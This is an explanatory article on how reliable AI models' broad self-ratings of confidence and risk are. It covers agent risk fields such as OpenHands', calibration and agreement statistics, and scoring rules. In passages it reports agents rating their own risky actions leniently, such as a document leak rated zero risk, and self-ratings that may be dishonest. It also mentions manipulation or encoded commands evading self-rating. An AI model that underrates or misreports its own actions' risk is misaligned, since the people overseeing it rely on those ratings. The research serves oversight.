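# How reliable AI models are when they rate themselves in broad categories

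## What a coarse self-assessment is

A coarse self-assessment is an AI model's rating of its own answer, action, ability or work on a scale of a few ordered categories, such as low, medium and high. People use these ratings to decide which answers to double-check, which actions to stop and which tasks to give a model.

A user might ask a coding agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself, to fix a bug in a web application. The agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the program's code. Before anyone reads the patch, the agent has to label its security risk low, medium or high. The patch goes in if the label is low, but the agent stops and waits for a person if it is high.

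OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, adds a required security-risk field to every tool that can change something on the computer, according to its technical documentation. The model fills in the field as it writes the command, and the software copies the value without a second model checking it. A separate component then decides whether to ask the user. According to *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), the developers separated the rating from the decision so that anyone can replace the rating method or the blocking rule without changing the rest of the agent.

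OpenHands' user guide *Security & Action Confirmation* defines low risk as safe operations with minimal security impact, medium as moderate impact with review recommended, and high as significant impact that requires confirmation. A fourth value, unknown, is for actions whose risk the system could not determine. By default, the agent stops only for high and unknown. A patch rated medium therefore goes through without the recommended review, so the model's choice between medium and high determines whether the agent stops for confirmation.

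One line in the guide describes the rater as a separate language model, but according to the technical documentation and *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the OpenHands agent rates its own actions. The study also found that OpenHands now offers fixed rules alongside the self-rating. These rules look for known dangerous commands, and when several checks disagree, the system can take the worst verdict. OpenHands offers the rules because, according to its guide, someone can manipulate the model, and encoding tricks can hide a dangerous command from it.

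### Bands

A band is one of a few ordered categories, such as low, medium and high. The order alone doesn't specify how far apart the bands are or where one ends and the next begins.

Some bands have numerical cutoffs. The US National Vulnerability Database turns software flaws' scores, from 0 to 10, into severity labels. Under version 3.0 of the scoring system, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and anything from 9.0 up is critical. Version 2.0 had no critical band, so a score of 9.5 was high. Readers therefore need to know which version produced a label to interpret it.

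Other bands are defined only in words. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) that different experts could reach significantly different results unless each level has a very clear definition or meaningful examples. NIST was writing about human assessors, but a model given only the word "medium" faces the same difficulty.

A category can also combine two quantities. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) contains a rubric for grading agents' actions, and its labels combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. "Likely Mild Risk" and "Possible Severe Risk" both score 1, so someone who sees only the score can't tell a likely mild harm from a possible severe one.

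### What the model is rating

A self-assessment can have four different objects, and they differ most in how anyone could find out whether the rating was right.

The simplest object is an answer the model has already given. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring the metacognition of AI*, had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 answer two-way questions and then rate their confidence on a five-point scale. In one task the model had to guess whether a sentence was missing a "the". The researchers knew the truth because they had removed the word themselves. (Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two of the five points on that task, so a scale with five bands on paper may have fewer in practice.)

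The correct rating is harder to establish for an action, whether taken or proposed. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate code patches and other agent actions, mostly on scales from 0 to 10, which are finer than bands. They could check ratings of a patch's correctness by running the project's tests. No such test exists for 200 computer-use situations, such as phishing emails and malware pop-ups, so they estimated the risk themselves. Outcomes aren't a reliable check either, because a person may block a harmful action before it does damage, and a reckless action may turn out fine by luck.

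When a model rates an ability it has not yet used, it is making a forecast. Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, rates its confidence green, yellow or red at the start of a session, after making a plan, and whenever it answers a question about the code. Users can also have it score a list of tasks before starting any of them, and then assign only the promising ones. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) reports that work rated green was twice as likely as work rated red to lead to a merged pull request, meaning a code change that the project accepted. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and it omits the underlying rates, which could be 80% and 40% or 10% and 5%. The comparison is also harder to interpret because Devin asks clarifying questions when its rating is not green, so the rating changes the work that is later used to test it.

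Last, a model can rate its share in a body of work, as Claude does for Anthropic's index of automated AI research when it judges how far it led a project and how far people did. Ground truth is weakest for this kind of rating, because people have to agree on how to divide the credit before a rating can be right or wrong. A count of the model's output is different. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a company's figure for how much code Claude produces, which need not involve any judgement by Claude about its own role. The Next Web also reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, which is one reason not to treat a share of the code as a share of the work.

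### Why people ask for bands

Many decisions require only a broad category. CERT/CC's *Representing Information for Decisions About Vulnerabilities*, a guide from a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, states that "Decisions are not numbers." A parent whose child has a temperature of 40.5°C goes to the hospital, and a second decimal place would not change that. *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sorts software flaws into four possible decisions, one of which, Track, means that no action is necessary for now. The OpenHands agent either asks the user or goes ahead, so a risk score from 0 to 100 would still have to be converted into one of those two choices.

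A fine scale can also seem more precise than it is. The vulnerability scores behind the NVD's labels are accurate only to about half a point, so CERT/CC reckons that a score of 8.9 is really 60% high and 40% critical. Dividing the scale into bands does not solve this, because all the uncertainty about a borderline case is then about which of two labels to choose. Bands also make it difficult to rank the risks within a set, as NIST points out, because there are so few values. If an agent labels forty actions high, its user cannot tell from the labels which to look at first.

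Bands also disclose less than written answers. Suppose a company wants to know how much a model could help somebody make a dangerous pathogen. A good written answer would describe which steps the model can explain and which obstacles it can remove, so the company would then have a hazardous document to guard. The rating "high" contains none of those details. The drawback is that readers can't inspect the reasoning, and NIST recommends attaching reasons to a rating because they make the result easier for others to repeat. A company could show the reasons to a few cleared reviewers and publish only the band, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

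A band is also easier to check than an essay. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, note that the standard calibration measures need only two inputs for each item: a confidence score and a judgement of whether the output was correct. A band with a stated meaning can supply the confidence score, so evaluators can compare a large set of bands directly with the outcomes. Someone would have to interpret each essay first, and two readers may well interpret it differently. Bands lose this advantage where nobody can establish the outcome.

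### What "reliable" means

People may mean any of five properties when they call a rating reliable, and a model can have some of them without the others.

Accuracy is how often the model picks the correct band, judged against the ground truth, meaning the fact as established independently of the rating. High accuracy can hide serious failures. If 95 of 100 commands are harmless, a model that labels them all low risk is 95% accurate but misses every dangerous one. The accuracy of a rating is also distinct from the accuracy of the work it describes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that both answer correctly 90% of the time. If one flags its mistakes and the other sounds equally sure throughout, the first is much more useful, although an ordinary benchmark would score them the same.

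A model's self-assessments are calibrated when the share of correct answers in each band matches the accuracy that the band stands for. If "high confidence" means being right at least 90% of the time, then at least 90% of the answers with that label should be right. A "high" rating with no defined accuracy is neither well nor badly calibrated. Even calibrated ratings may be useless for separating right answers from wrong ones, as when a model always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time.

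Discrimination is how well the ratings separate right from wrong, or risky from safe, regardless of how high the ratings are on average. Servajean and Servajean describe a participant who reports 100% confidence in every correct response and 99% in every incorrect one. These ratings separate the two groups perfectly, but the participant is very overconfident about the incorrect responses. Whether poor discrimination or overconfidence is worse depends on how the ratings are used. Someone who knows about the overconfidence can raise the threshold for accepting a response above 99% and still catch every error, while someone who takes 99% at face value will act on wrong answers.

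Consistency under rewording means that a model gives the same item the same band when the question changes in ways that should not matter. Khullar and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, in a simulated office, sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the action appeared as its own earlier step. OpenHands shows a more direct sensitivity to wording, perhaps unintentionally. Its demonstration script asks the agent to print "hello world" and adds, in capitals, a request to mark this as a high-risk action. An agent that complies puts a harmless command in the top band because it was asked to. A consistent model can still be inaccurate, for example if it rates deleting a whole disk as low risk under every phrasing.

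A self-rating is honest here if it matches the view that the model's other behaviour shows it to hold. Suppose a flaw in a software library is discovered after a model's training has ended. The model rates a patch that uses the library as low risk, recommends the library to other users, and takes no precautions when it runs the code itself. Its rating is wrong but honest. If a model instead rates its own patch as low risk but points out the security hole whenever it reviews the same code for someone else, its rating is also wrong, and there is reason to doubt that it is honest.

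A mismatch is only grounds for doubting the model's honesty, because it can have innocent causes. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a stated confidence depends both on whether the model internally registers its uncertainty and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. The title of *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* describes another possibility, that an agent has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it when it acts. Khullar and colleagues likewise think the leniency they measured is unlikely to have the same roots as deliberate collusion between AI systems to hide misconduct. Innocent causes may affect a user who relies on the label in much the same way as dishonesty, but they would need a different remedy. Honesty is probably the hardest of the five properties to establish, since it takes evidence about the model's behaviour well beyond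 the rating itself.

### Ratings that developers give their models

Developers and their customers also sort AI systems into bands, often with the same words. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, scores a system on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility and the sensitivity of the data. In a worked example, a tool that autocompletes code averages only 1.17 but is classed as Tier 2, medium risk, because its highest single score is 2. People apply the scheme, and the tool has no part in its own classification.

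The risk levels in system cards are outside ratings of this kind. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, and some developers use it to state whether a model has reached a certain level of danger in a field such as cyberattacks. A model may well have summarised the test results or drafted the paragraph, but the level is still a human judgement because people at the company set the thresholds, weigh the evidence and are responsible for the decision. If the level proves too low, the company's tests or judgement were wrong, which is not by itself evidence of how well the model can rate itself.

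System cards also offer little evidence on self-ratings. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none reported calibration, though all gave results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. They present this as an illustration and not a full survey, and they mention one older exception, the GPT-4 technical report. Most of the evidence on how far to trust a model's own bands therefore has to come from separate experiments.

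## How the accuracy and calibration of bands are measured

Those experiments compare a model's bands with the ground truth, and the same ratings can look excellent on one statistic and poor on another. In a made-up example, a model rates the risk of 200 of its outputs. Experts have independently established that 100 are low risk, 60 medium and 40 high.

| True risk | Rated low | Rated medium | Rated high | Total |
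|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 85 | 12 | 3 | 100 |
| Medium | 25 | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| High | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 60 | 20 | 200 |

### Counting matches

The simplest measure is exact agreement. The model picks the correct band for 85 + 30 + 12 = 127 of the 200 outputs, or 63.5%. Agreement within one band also counts ratings that are off by one band. The other 13 ratings are off by two (3 low-risk outputs rated high and 10 high-risk outputs rated low), so agreement within one band is 187 out of 200, or 93.5%.

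On a three-band scale, a rater who always says "medium" would score 100% for within-one-level accuracy, because no band is more than one step from the middle. This rater is exactly right only 30% of the time and never flags a dangerous output. The strategy works less well on a longer scale, but staying near the middle still helps. This matters when interpreting the 97% within-one-level figure for Anthropic's index of automated AI research.

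The top band matters most to someone who uses the ratings to stop dangerous actions. The model rates 12 of the 40 high-risk outputs high, so it catches 30% of them. It rates 18 of the others medium and 10 low, and an agent with OpenHands' default settings would let all 28 through. Of the 20 outputs the model rates high, 12 really are high risk, so the precision of "high" is 60%.

With only 20 cases, the accuracy of the "high" label is uncertain. A Wilson interval, a standard margin of error for proportions from small samples, contains the underlying rates for which a result like 12 in 20 would not be surprising. At the 95% level, its centre is (0.6 + 1.96²/40) / (1 + 1.96²/20), or about 0.58, and it extends about 0.20 each way, from 39% to 78%. The model's "high" ratings could therefore be right anywhere from less than half the time to almost four times in five. Halving the width of the interval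 would require roughly four times as many "high" labels, so the experts would have to check about 800 outputs if the mix stays the same.

### Agreement beyond chance

Some of the 127 matches would have happened if the model had assigned its labels at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The model labels 60% of the outputs "low" and half of the outputs are low risk, so chance would produce a match on "low" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. The same calculation gives 9% for medium and 2% for high, for a total of 41%. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.635 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41) = 0.38. The rater that always assigns "medium" gets a kappa of 0, because its 30% agreement equals the agreement expected by chance.

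Plain kappa treats rating a high-risk output medium as just as wrong as rating it low. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' work, also reports a linearly weighted kappa for ordered verdicts because the two mistakes are not equally bad. With three bands, linear weighting gives half credit for a one-step error, which raises the model's agreement to 0.785 and the chance level to 0.62, giving a weighted kappa of 0.43. Quadratic weights, which give three-quarters credit for a one-step error, would raise kappa to 0.49. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, a paper on ordered ratings in medicine, recommends linear weights for studies of agreement and quadratic weights for studies of reliability. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both when some disagreements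 matter more than others.

Kappa values are also grouped into bands. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) follows a common convention in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair", so agreement in the table is fair by unweighted kappa and moderate by weighted kappa. *Reliability of a White Striping Scoring System*, a study of scores for a muscle defect in turkeys, follows nearly the same convention and rightly warns that the labels are arbitrary.

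Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa for current models. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 models acting as judges on MT-Bench, where a judge says which of two answers is better or calls a tie. Raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and matched the reference verdict 84.9% of the time. The paper attributes the gap to the balanced mix of verdicts in MT-Bench, but this doesn't seem to fit its numbers. Three equally common verdicts would give a chance agreement of one third, while Gemini's figures imply about 69%, so one verdict was probably much more common than the others.

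Kappa also changes with the mix of cases, even if the model behaves the same way. Suppose the table had 1,000 low-risk outputs instead of 100, and the model split them in the same proportions. Exact agreement would rise from 63.5% to 81%, because the model is good at recognising low-risk outputs. Kappa would fall from 0.38 to 0.27. The model would still catch 30% of the high-risk outputs, but the precision of "high" would drop from 60% to 26%, because the model would now rate 30 low-risk outputs as "high". A test with many high-risk outputs can therefore make a label look much more trustworthy than it will be in ordinary use, where most outputs are low-risk.

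Kappa becomes hard to use when nearly all ratings fall in one category. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, ratings of the summaries' form agreed exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, nominally worse than chance. The ratings were so concentrated that the agreement expected by chance was about as high as the actual agreement, and a few disagreements made kappa negative. If both raters give everything the same label, kappa is zero divided by zero, which *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports as 0.

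The sensible response is to publish the whole table. If that isn't done, the medical guide recommends reporting how the cases are spread over the scale, along with one raw measure and one corrected for chance. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, adds a separate check at the point where a decision changes, because a judge who is always too strict by the same amount can correlate very well with human graders and still fail students the graders would pass. In the example, if the only decision is whether to stop an output as high risk, the model agrees with the experts in 164 of 200 cases (82%), with a kappa of 0.31.

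### Bands that stand for probabilities

Bands can also stand for ranges of probability. Suppose low now means that an output has a below 30% chance of being truly high risk, medium means 30% to 70%, and high means above 70%. In the table, 10 of the 120 outputs rated low are high risk (8%), as are 18 of the 60 rated medium (30%) and 12 of the 20 rated high (60%). The low band is therefore calibrated, and the medium band barely is. The high band appears to overstate the risk, but the interval around its 60% reaches 78%, so 20 cases are too few to establish that it is miscalibrated.

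The usual measures need a single number for each rating, such as the midpoint of its band, which here is 15%, 50% or 85%. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between that number and the observed rate, weighted by how many ratings each band contains, and is 0 for a perfectly calibrated rater. The gaps here are about 7, 20 and 25 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.067 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.125.

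Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that ECE depends on how researchers group the ratings, and that researchers often don't justify their choice. Bands fix the groups in advance, but researchers must still choose a number to represent each band. If they used 10%, 50% and 90% instead of the midpoints, the same labels would have an ECE of 0.10.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), calculated for each output and then averaged. Lower scores are better. A high-risk output rated 15% contributes a squared difference of 0.85² = 0.72, while one rated 85% contributes 0.02. The model's Brier score is 0.154.

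AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen high-risk output is rated higher than a randomly chosen lower-risk one, with ties counting as half. The example contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs. The high-risk output is rated higher in 59% of them and the same in another 31%, so the AUROC is 0.75. Ties this common are typical of short scales, because with only three labels, many outputs share the same one.

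The three measures can disagree sharply about which ratings are best:

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's bands, read as 15%, 50% and 85% | 0.125 | 0.154 | 0.75 |
| "20%" for every output | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| The model's bands, read as 8%, 30% and 60% | 0 | 0.133 | 0.75 |

The constant label "20%" is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the 200 outputs are high risk, but it doesn't help anyone decide which outputs to check first. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point about constant confidence in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. When they trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. Even by Brier score, the model's bands are only slightly better than the constant label.

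The last row keeps the model's labels and corrects what they stand for. AUROC stays the same, since the order of the labels hasn't changed, and both of the other scores improve. A developer who knows what a model's bands really mean can therefore fix poor calibration without touching the model, but can't fix poor discrimination that way. (The ECE of 0 here is automatic, as the corrected numbers come from the same 200 outputs. A fair test would use new ones.)

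### How much of its knowledge the model uses

Ratings are also harder to evaluate when a model rates its own answers, because a model that is better at the task usually finds it easier to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean argue that researchers should separate these two abilities with a method from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on noisy evidence.

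When a model guesses whether a sentence is missing a "the", signal detection theory assumes that each sentence gives it some amount of evidence that the word is missing. The amounts for intact sentences follow a bell curve, and the amounts for altered sentences follow another with a higher average. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between their averages is the model's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). The model answers "missing" whenever the evidence is above a threshold, c.

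Both quantities can be calculated from two rates. The hit rate H is the share of altered sentences that the model calls altered, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of intact sentences that it calls altered. The formulas are d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0.

If only "high" counts as an alarm for the 200 outputs, the hit rate is 30%, the false-alarm rate is 5%, d′ is 1.12 and c is 1.08. If "medium" counts too, the hit rate is 75%, the false-alarm rate is 31%, d′ is 1.16 and c is −0.09. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, but the threshold (c) falls sharply. A developer could therefore catch more dangerous outputs by also acting on the medium label, without waiting for a more knowledgeable model.

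An ideal observer rates its confidence using the same evidence it used to choose its answer. It is very confident when the evidence is far from the answer threshold and unsure when it is close. How well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones depends on d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that researchers observed. In the standard method, researchers hold the answer threshold at the same relative position, c/d′, and search for the meta-d′ and confidence thresholds that make the observed ratings most likely.

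The efficiency ratio, or M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information the model used to answer. At a ratio of 0.7, the ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with 70% of the model's sensitivity.

The argument for the ratio is that ordinary measures of discrimination mix the ability to answer questions with the ability to judge those answers. Consider two ideal observers with no leaning towards either answer. One has a d′ of 1, answers 69% of questions correctly, and has confidence ratings with an AUROC of 0.66. The other has a d′ of 2, answers 84% correctly, and reaches an AUROC of 0.80. Both have a ratio of 1, but AUROC alone would make the second observer seem better at judging itself.

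On the missing-word task, GPT-5's d′ was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium-2508, but Servajean and Servajean could not establish a practically meaningful difference in efficiency. When judging whether sentences were positive or negative, the three models had similar d′, but GPT-5's efficiency ratio was 0.16 higher than DeepSeek's. Overall, the ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had useful information that their confidence ratings left out.

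The method has some weaknesses, most of which Servajean and Servajean acknowledge. Recent work disputes that the ratio is fully independent of sensitivity and general overconfidence, and the length of the confidence scale can affect it. The standard form requires two possible answers and evidence that roughly follows the bell curves, though a newer alternative drops the second requirement. A good ratio also doesn't guarantee calibration, because a model can be efficient and still far too confident. The precision of the reported results is somewhat uncertain too, because the paper's methods section gives 20,000 sentences per estimate for one task and 10,000 for the others, while a figure caption gives a tenth of those numbers.

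### A score that makes the truthful band the best choice

Several of these measures reward unhelpful ratings. Always saying "medium" maximises agreement to within one band, and a constant label can bring ECE to zero. Targets for recall and precision have a similar problem. In *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021) describe a target for fire-weather warnings at their employer, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. Forecasters should catch at least 70% of events, and at most 40% of warnings should be false alarms. If they have caught plenty of events by late in the year but have issued too many false alarms, their best strategy for meeting the target is to warn only when they are nearly certain, even though this serves the public poorly.

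It is possible to score bands so that a rater does best by choosing the one it believes. For each boundary t between two bands, a rating above t earns 1 − t points if the event happens and loses t points if it doesn't. A rating below t earns nothing either way. If the rater thinks the event has probability p, going above the boundary has an expected gain of

p × (1 − t) − (1 − p) × t = p − t.

The gain is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t. The rater should therefore cross every boundary below p, its real estimate, and no others, which means choosing the band that contains p.

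With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, a medium rating crosses one boundary and a high rating crosses both. For a rater who thinks the event is as likely as not, the points come out as follows:

| Rating | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Expected points if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| High | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

At p = 0.5, crossing the boundary at 0.3 gains 0.2 points on average and crossing the boundary at 0.7 loses 0.2, so "medium" is the best choice. At p = 0.8, the expected score is 0.5 for "medium" and 0.6 for "high", so "high" is best. At p = 0.2, both expected scores are negative, so the rater should say "low".

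Taggart and colleagues give the same rule in terms of penalties. Their example rates the chance of lightning as low, medium or high, with boundaries at 0.33 and 0.67. At a boundary t, a false alarm is penalized by t and a miss by 1 − t. This changes the total by an amount that depends only on whether the event happened, so the best rating is the same. They also let designers give some boundaries more weight than others, which changes how much a mistake counts but not which band is truthful.

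The rule gives the model 4 points for the 200 outputs. Its medium labels earn 0 overall, because exactly 30% of those outputs are high risk, and its high labels earn 12 − 8 = 4. Rating everything low would score 0, and rating everything medium would score −20. The model would have done better to label its 20 "high" outputs medium, which would have earned 6 points. Only 60% of them are high risk, and the high band is for probabilities above 70%.

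*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) extends the rule to ratings that combine likelihood with severity. The forecaster gives a separate likelihood band for each of several overlapping levels of severity, such as "at least moderate", "at least severe" and "extreme". The overlap matters if, for example, a service issues a warning only when some level has a probability of 10% or more. If the levels were separate, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme harm would trigger no warning, while a forecast of 11% for moderate harm and no chance of anything worse would trigger one. With overlapping levels, the first forecast counts as a 27% chance of at least moderate harm, which triggers a warning.

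All of this assumes that the rater has an estimate of the probability and tries to get the best score. A model that has never encountered the scoring rule, or whose training rewarded something else, can't be assumed to do this. The rule still works as a measuring tool, because ratings closer to the real probabilities score better on average.

### Scoring confidence by what it is used for

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) applies similar reasoning to a user's decision whether to accept a model's answer or have it abstain. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who accepts an answer only if the model's stated confidence is at least a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A user with t = 0.5 loses 1 point for a wrong answer, while a more cautious user with t = 0.9 loses 9.

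Different users have different thresholds, so the score averages over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. If the model states confidence s, only users with thresholds up to s accept the answer. Adding up their gains and losses gives s points for a correct answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where ln is the natural logarithm. An answer with 90% confidence earns 0.9 if it is right and −1.4 if it is wrong. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.6, which cancels out four correct answers given with 90% confidence.

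The expected score is again highest when the stated confidence, s, equals the real chance of being correct, p. That expected score is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s). BAS is equivalent to the rule for bands with a boundary at every possible value of t, each weighted by 1/(1 − t), so the boundaries near certainty matter most.

Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, every model had a negative BAS, meaning that users would have done better on average if the model had always abstained. On the same questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (68.1% and 68.8%) and almost the same result on a standard measure of how well confidence ranks the answers. But their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with near-total confidence. These are not the newest models,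 so the results are more useful for understanding the measure than for judging current systems.

The researchers then recalibrated the confidence scores with a separate set of questions. Llama's ECE dropped from 68.1% to 1.5%, and its BAS rose from −2.97 to 0.024. The recalibrated scores were no longer harmful, but they were only slightly more useful than giving every answer the same confidence. Llama answered 19.4% of the questions correctly, and stating 19.4% confidence every time would have produced a BAS of 0.020.

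One drawback is that the penalty has no limit. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which applies BAS to agents, notes that a single failed run with near-certain confidence can dominate the score. This is a particular problem for bands, because someone has to decide what number the top band stands for. Suppose a model labels 20 answers "high confidence" and 12 are correct. The average score per answer is 0.23 if "high" is read as 60%, 0.09 if it is read as 85%, and −0.85 if it is read as 99%. At 100%, a single mistake would make the score minus infinity.

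BAS also assumes that someone acts on the stated confidence, but a model that decides for itself may not. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the prompt's penalty for wrong answers and compared each model's choice to answer or abstain with the best choice given its own stated confidence. The confidence ratings stayed about the same, as they should, but the models abstained too rarely, and their scores on difficult benchmarks fell well below zero. Servajean and Servajean found more flexibility in a simpler setting, where the prompt described one of two possible answers as risky. GPT-5 consistently required more evidence before giving the risky answer, with c moving below −0.6 or above 0.6 depending on which answer was risky. Shifting between two answers may be easier for models than abstaining.

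### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

When the truth is itself a band, Taggart and colleagues use a score that accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is, which the table so far does not. Rating an output one band too low counts as one miss, and two bands too low counts as two. Ratings that are too high count as false alarms in the same way. By this count, the model in the example has 63 misses and 23 false alarms. The rater who always says "medium" has 40 misses, one for each high-risk output, and 100 false alarms, one for each low-risk output.

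If misses and false alarms count equally, the model does better, with a total of 86 against the constant rater's 140. If a miss counts four times as much as a false alarm, the model's total is 275 and the constant rater's is 260. The ranking flips when a miss counts about 3.3 times as much. The constant rater uses no information about individual outputs, but it does better above that weight because the model puts so many medium- and high-risk outputs in the low band.

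However, users don't have to accept the model's bands as they are. Taggart and Wilke calculate the probability at which a warning becomes worthwhile by dividing the harm of a false alarm by the combined harm of a false alarm and a miss. In their example, residents of a river town consider a missed flood in the low-lying areas about three times as bad as a false alarm, so the service should warn when the probability of a flood there reaches 1/(1 + 3) = 25%.

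A user can apply the same formula to decide which labels to act on. The chance that an output is truly high risk is 8% under the low label, 30% under medium and 60% under high. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for stopping an output is 50%, so the user should stop only outputs rated high. Once a miss is more than 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls below 30% and the user should also stop outputs rated medium. Above 11 times, the user should stop outputs rated low too, so the ratings no longer affect the decision.

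Taggart and colleagues compared an automated system's rainfall forecasts for New South Wales with the Bureau of Meteorology's official forecasts, which meteorologists adjust by hand. They penalized a miss three times as heavily as a false alarm and weighted mistakes about very heavy rain four times as much as mistakes about heavy rain. The difference between the total penalties was not statistically significant, but misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. When the penalties are recalculated from the published counts with misses and false alarms weighted equally, the automated system's total is almost 40% lower than the official forecasts' total. If a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the official forecasts' total is about a quarter lower.

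## What the number and wording of the bands change

All of these scores are calculated on a scale that someone has chosen, and a model may rate the same answers differently if it is given different numbers or words to choose from.

Most researchers who want a model's confidence ask for a number from 0 to 100. *Rescaling Confidence* (Dai, 2026) compared that scale with shorter and more unusual ones. (A later version, by Dai and Wang, is titled *Beyond 0–100*.) The six main models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two models each from the LLaMA-4 and Qwen3 families. They answered 1,000 four-choice knowledge questions from MMLU, 1,319 maths problems from GSM8K, and 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. After each answer, the model gave its confidence as a whole number. The prompt always defined the bottom of the scale as "no confidence at all" and the top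 as "absolute certainty", so only the numbers changed between conditions.

### Clustering on round numbers

On the 0–100 scale, the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100, meaning absolute certainty, on 68% of the questions. It was right on 79% of those, compared with 78% of all questions, so a rating of 100 was almost no help in predicting whether an answer was right.

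*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) found a similarly narrow range when models recommended items from a catalogue and rated their confidence. The average confidence was between 67 and 86 for every combination of model and catalogue. The variance between models was about three times the variance between catalogues. For example, a Claude model averaged 72.9 and a Mistral model 84.8. A developer who called everything above 80 "high confidence" would therefore tend to put Mistral's recommendations in the top band and Claude's below it, whether or not Mistral's were better.

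It isn't clear why models cluster like this. Dai suggests that they pick familiar number tokens, the units of text a model produces, rather than converting an internal estimate into a number. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that some numbers are far more common than others in The Pile, a large collection of training text. But models don't seem to favour round numbers in general. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) found that models tuned to follow instructions avoid round numbers when they can pick any number, while models without this tuning do not. Models probably favour 90, 95 and 100 only when the question is about confidence.

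### Shorter, shifted and odd scales

Dai repeated the experiment with scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50. The table shows each model's clustering on the 0–100 scale and the efficiency ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) for three of the scales.

| Model | Most common rating on 0–100 | Share of top three ratings | Ratio on 0–5 | Ratio on 0–20 | Ratio on 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
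| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

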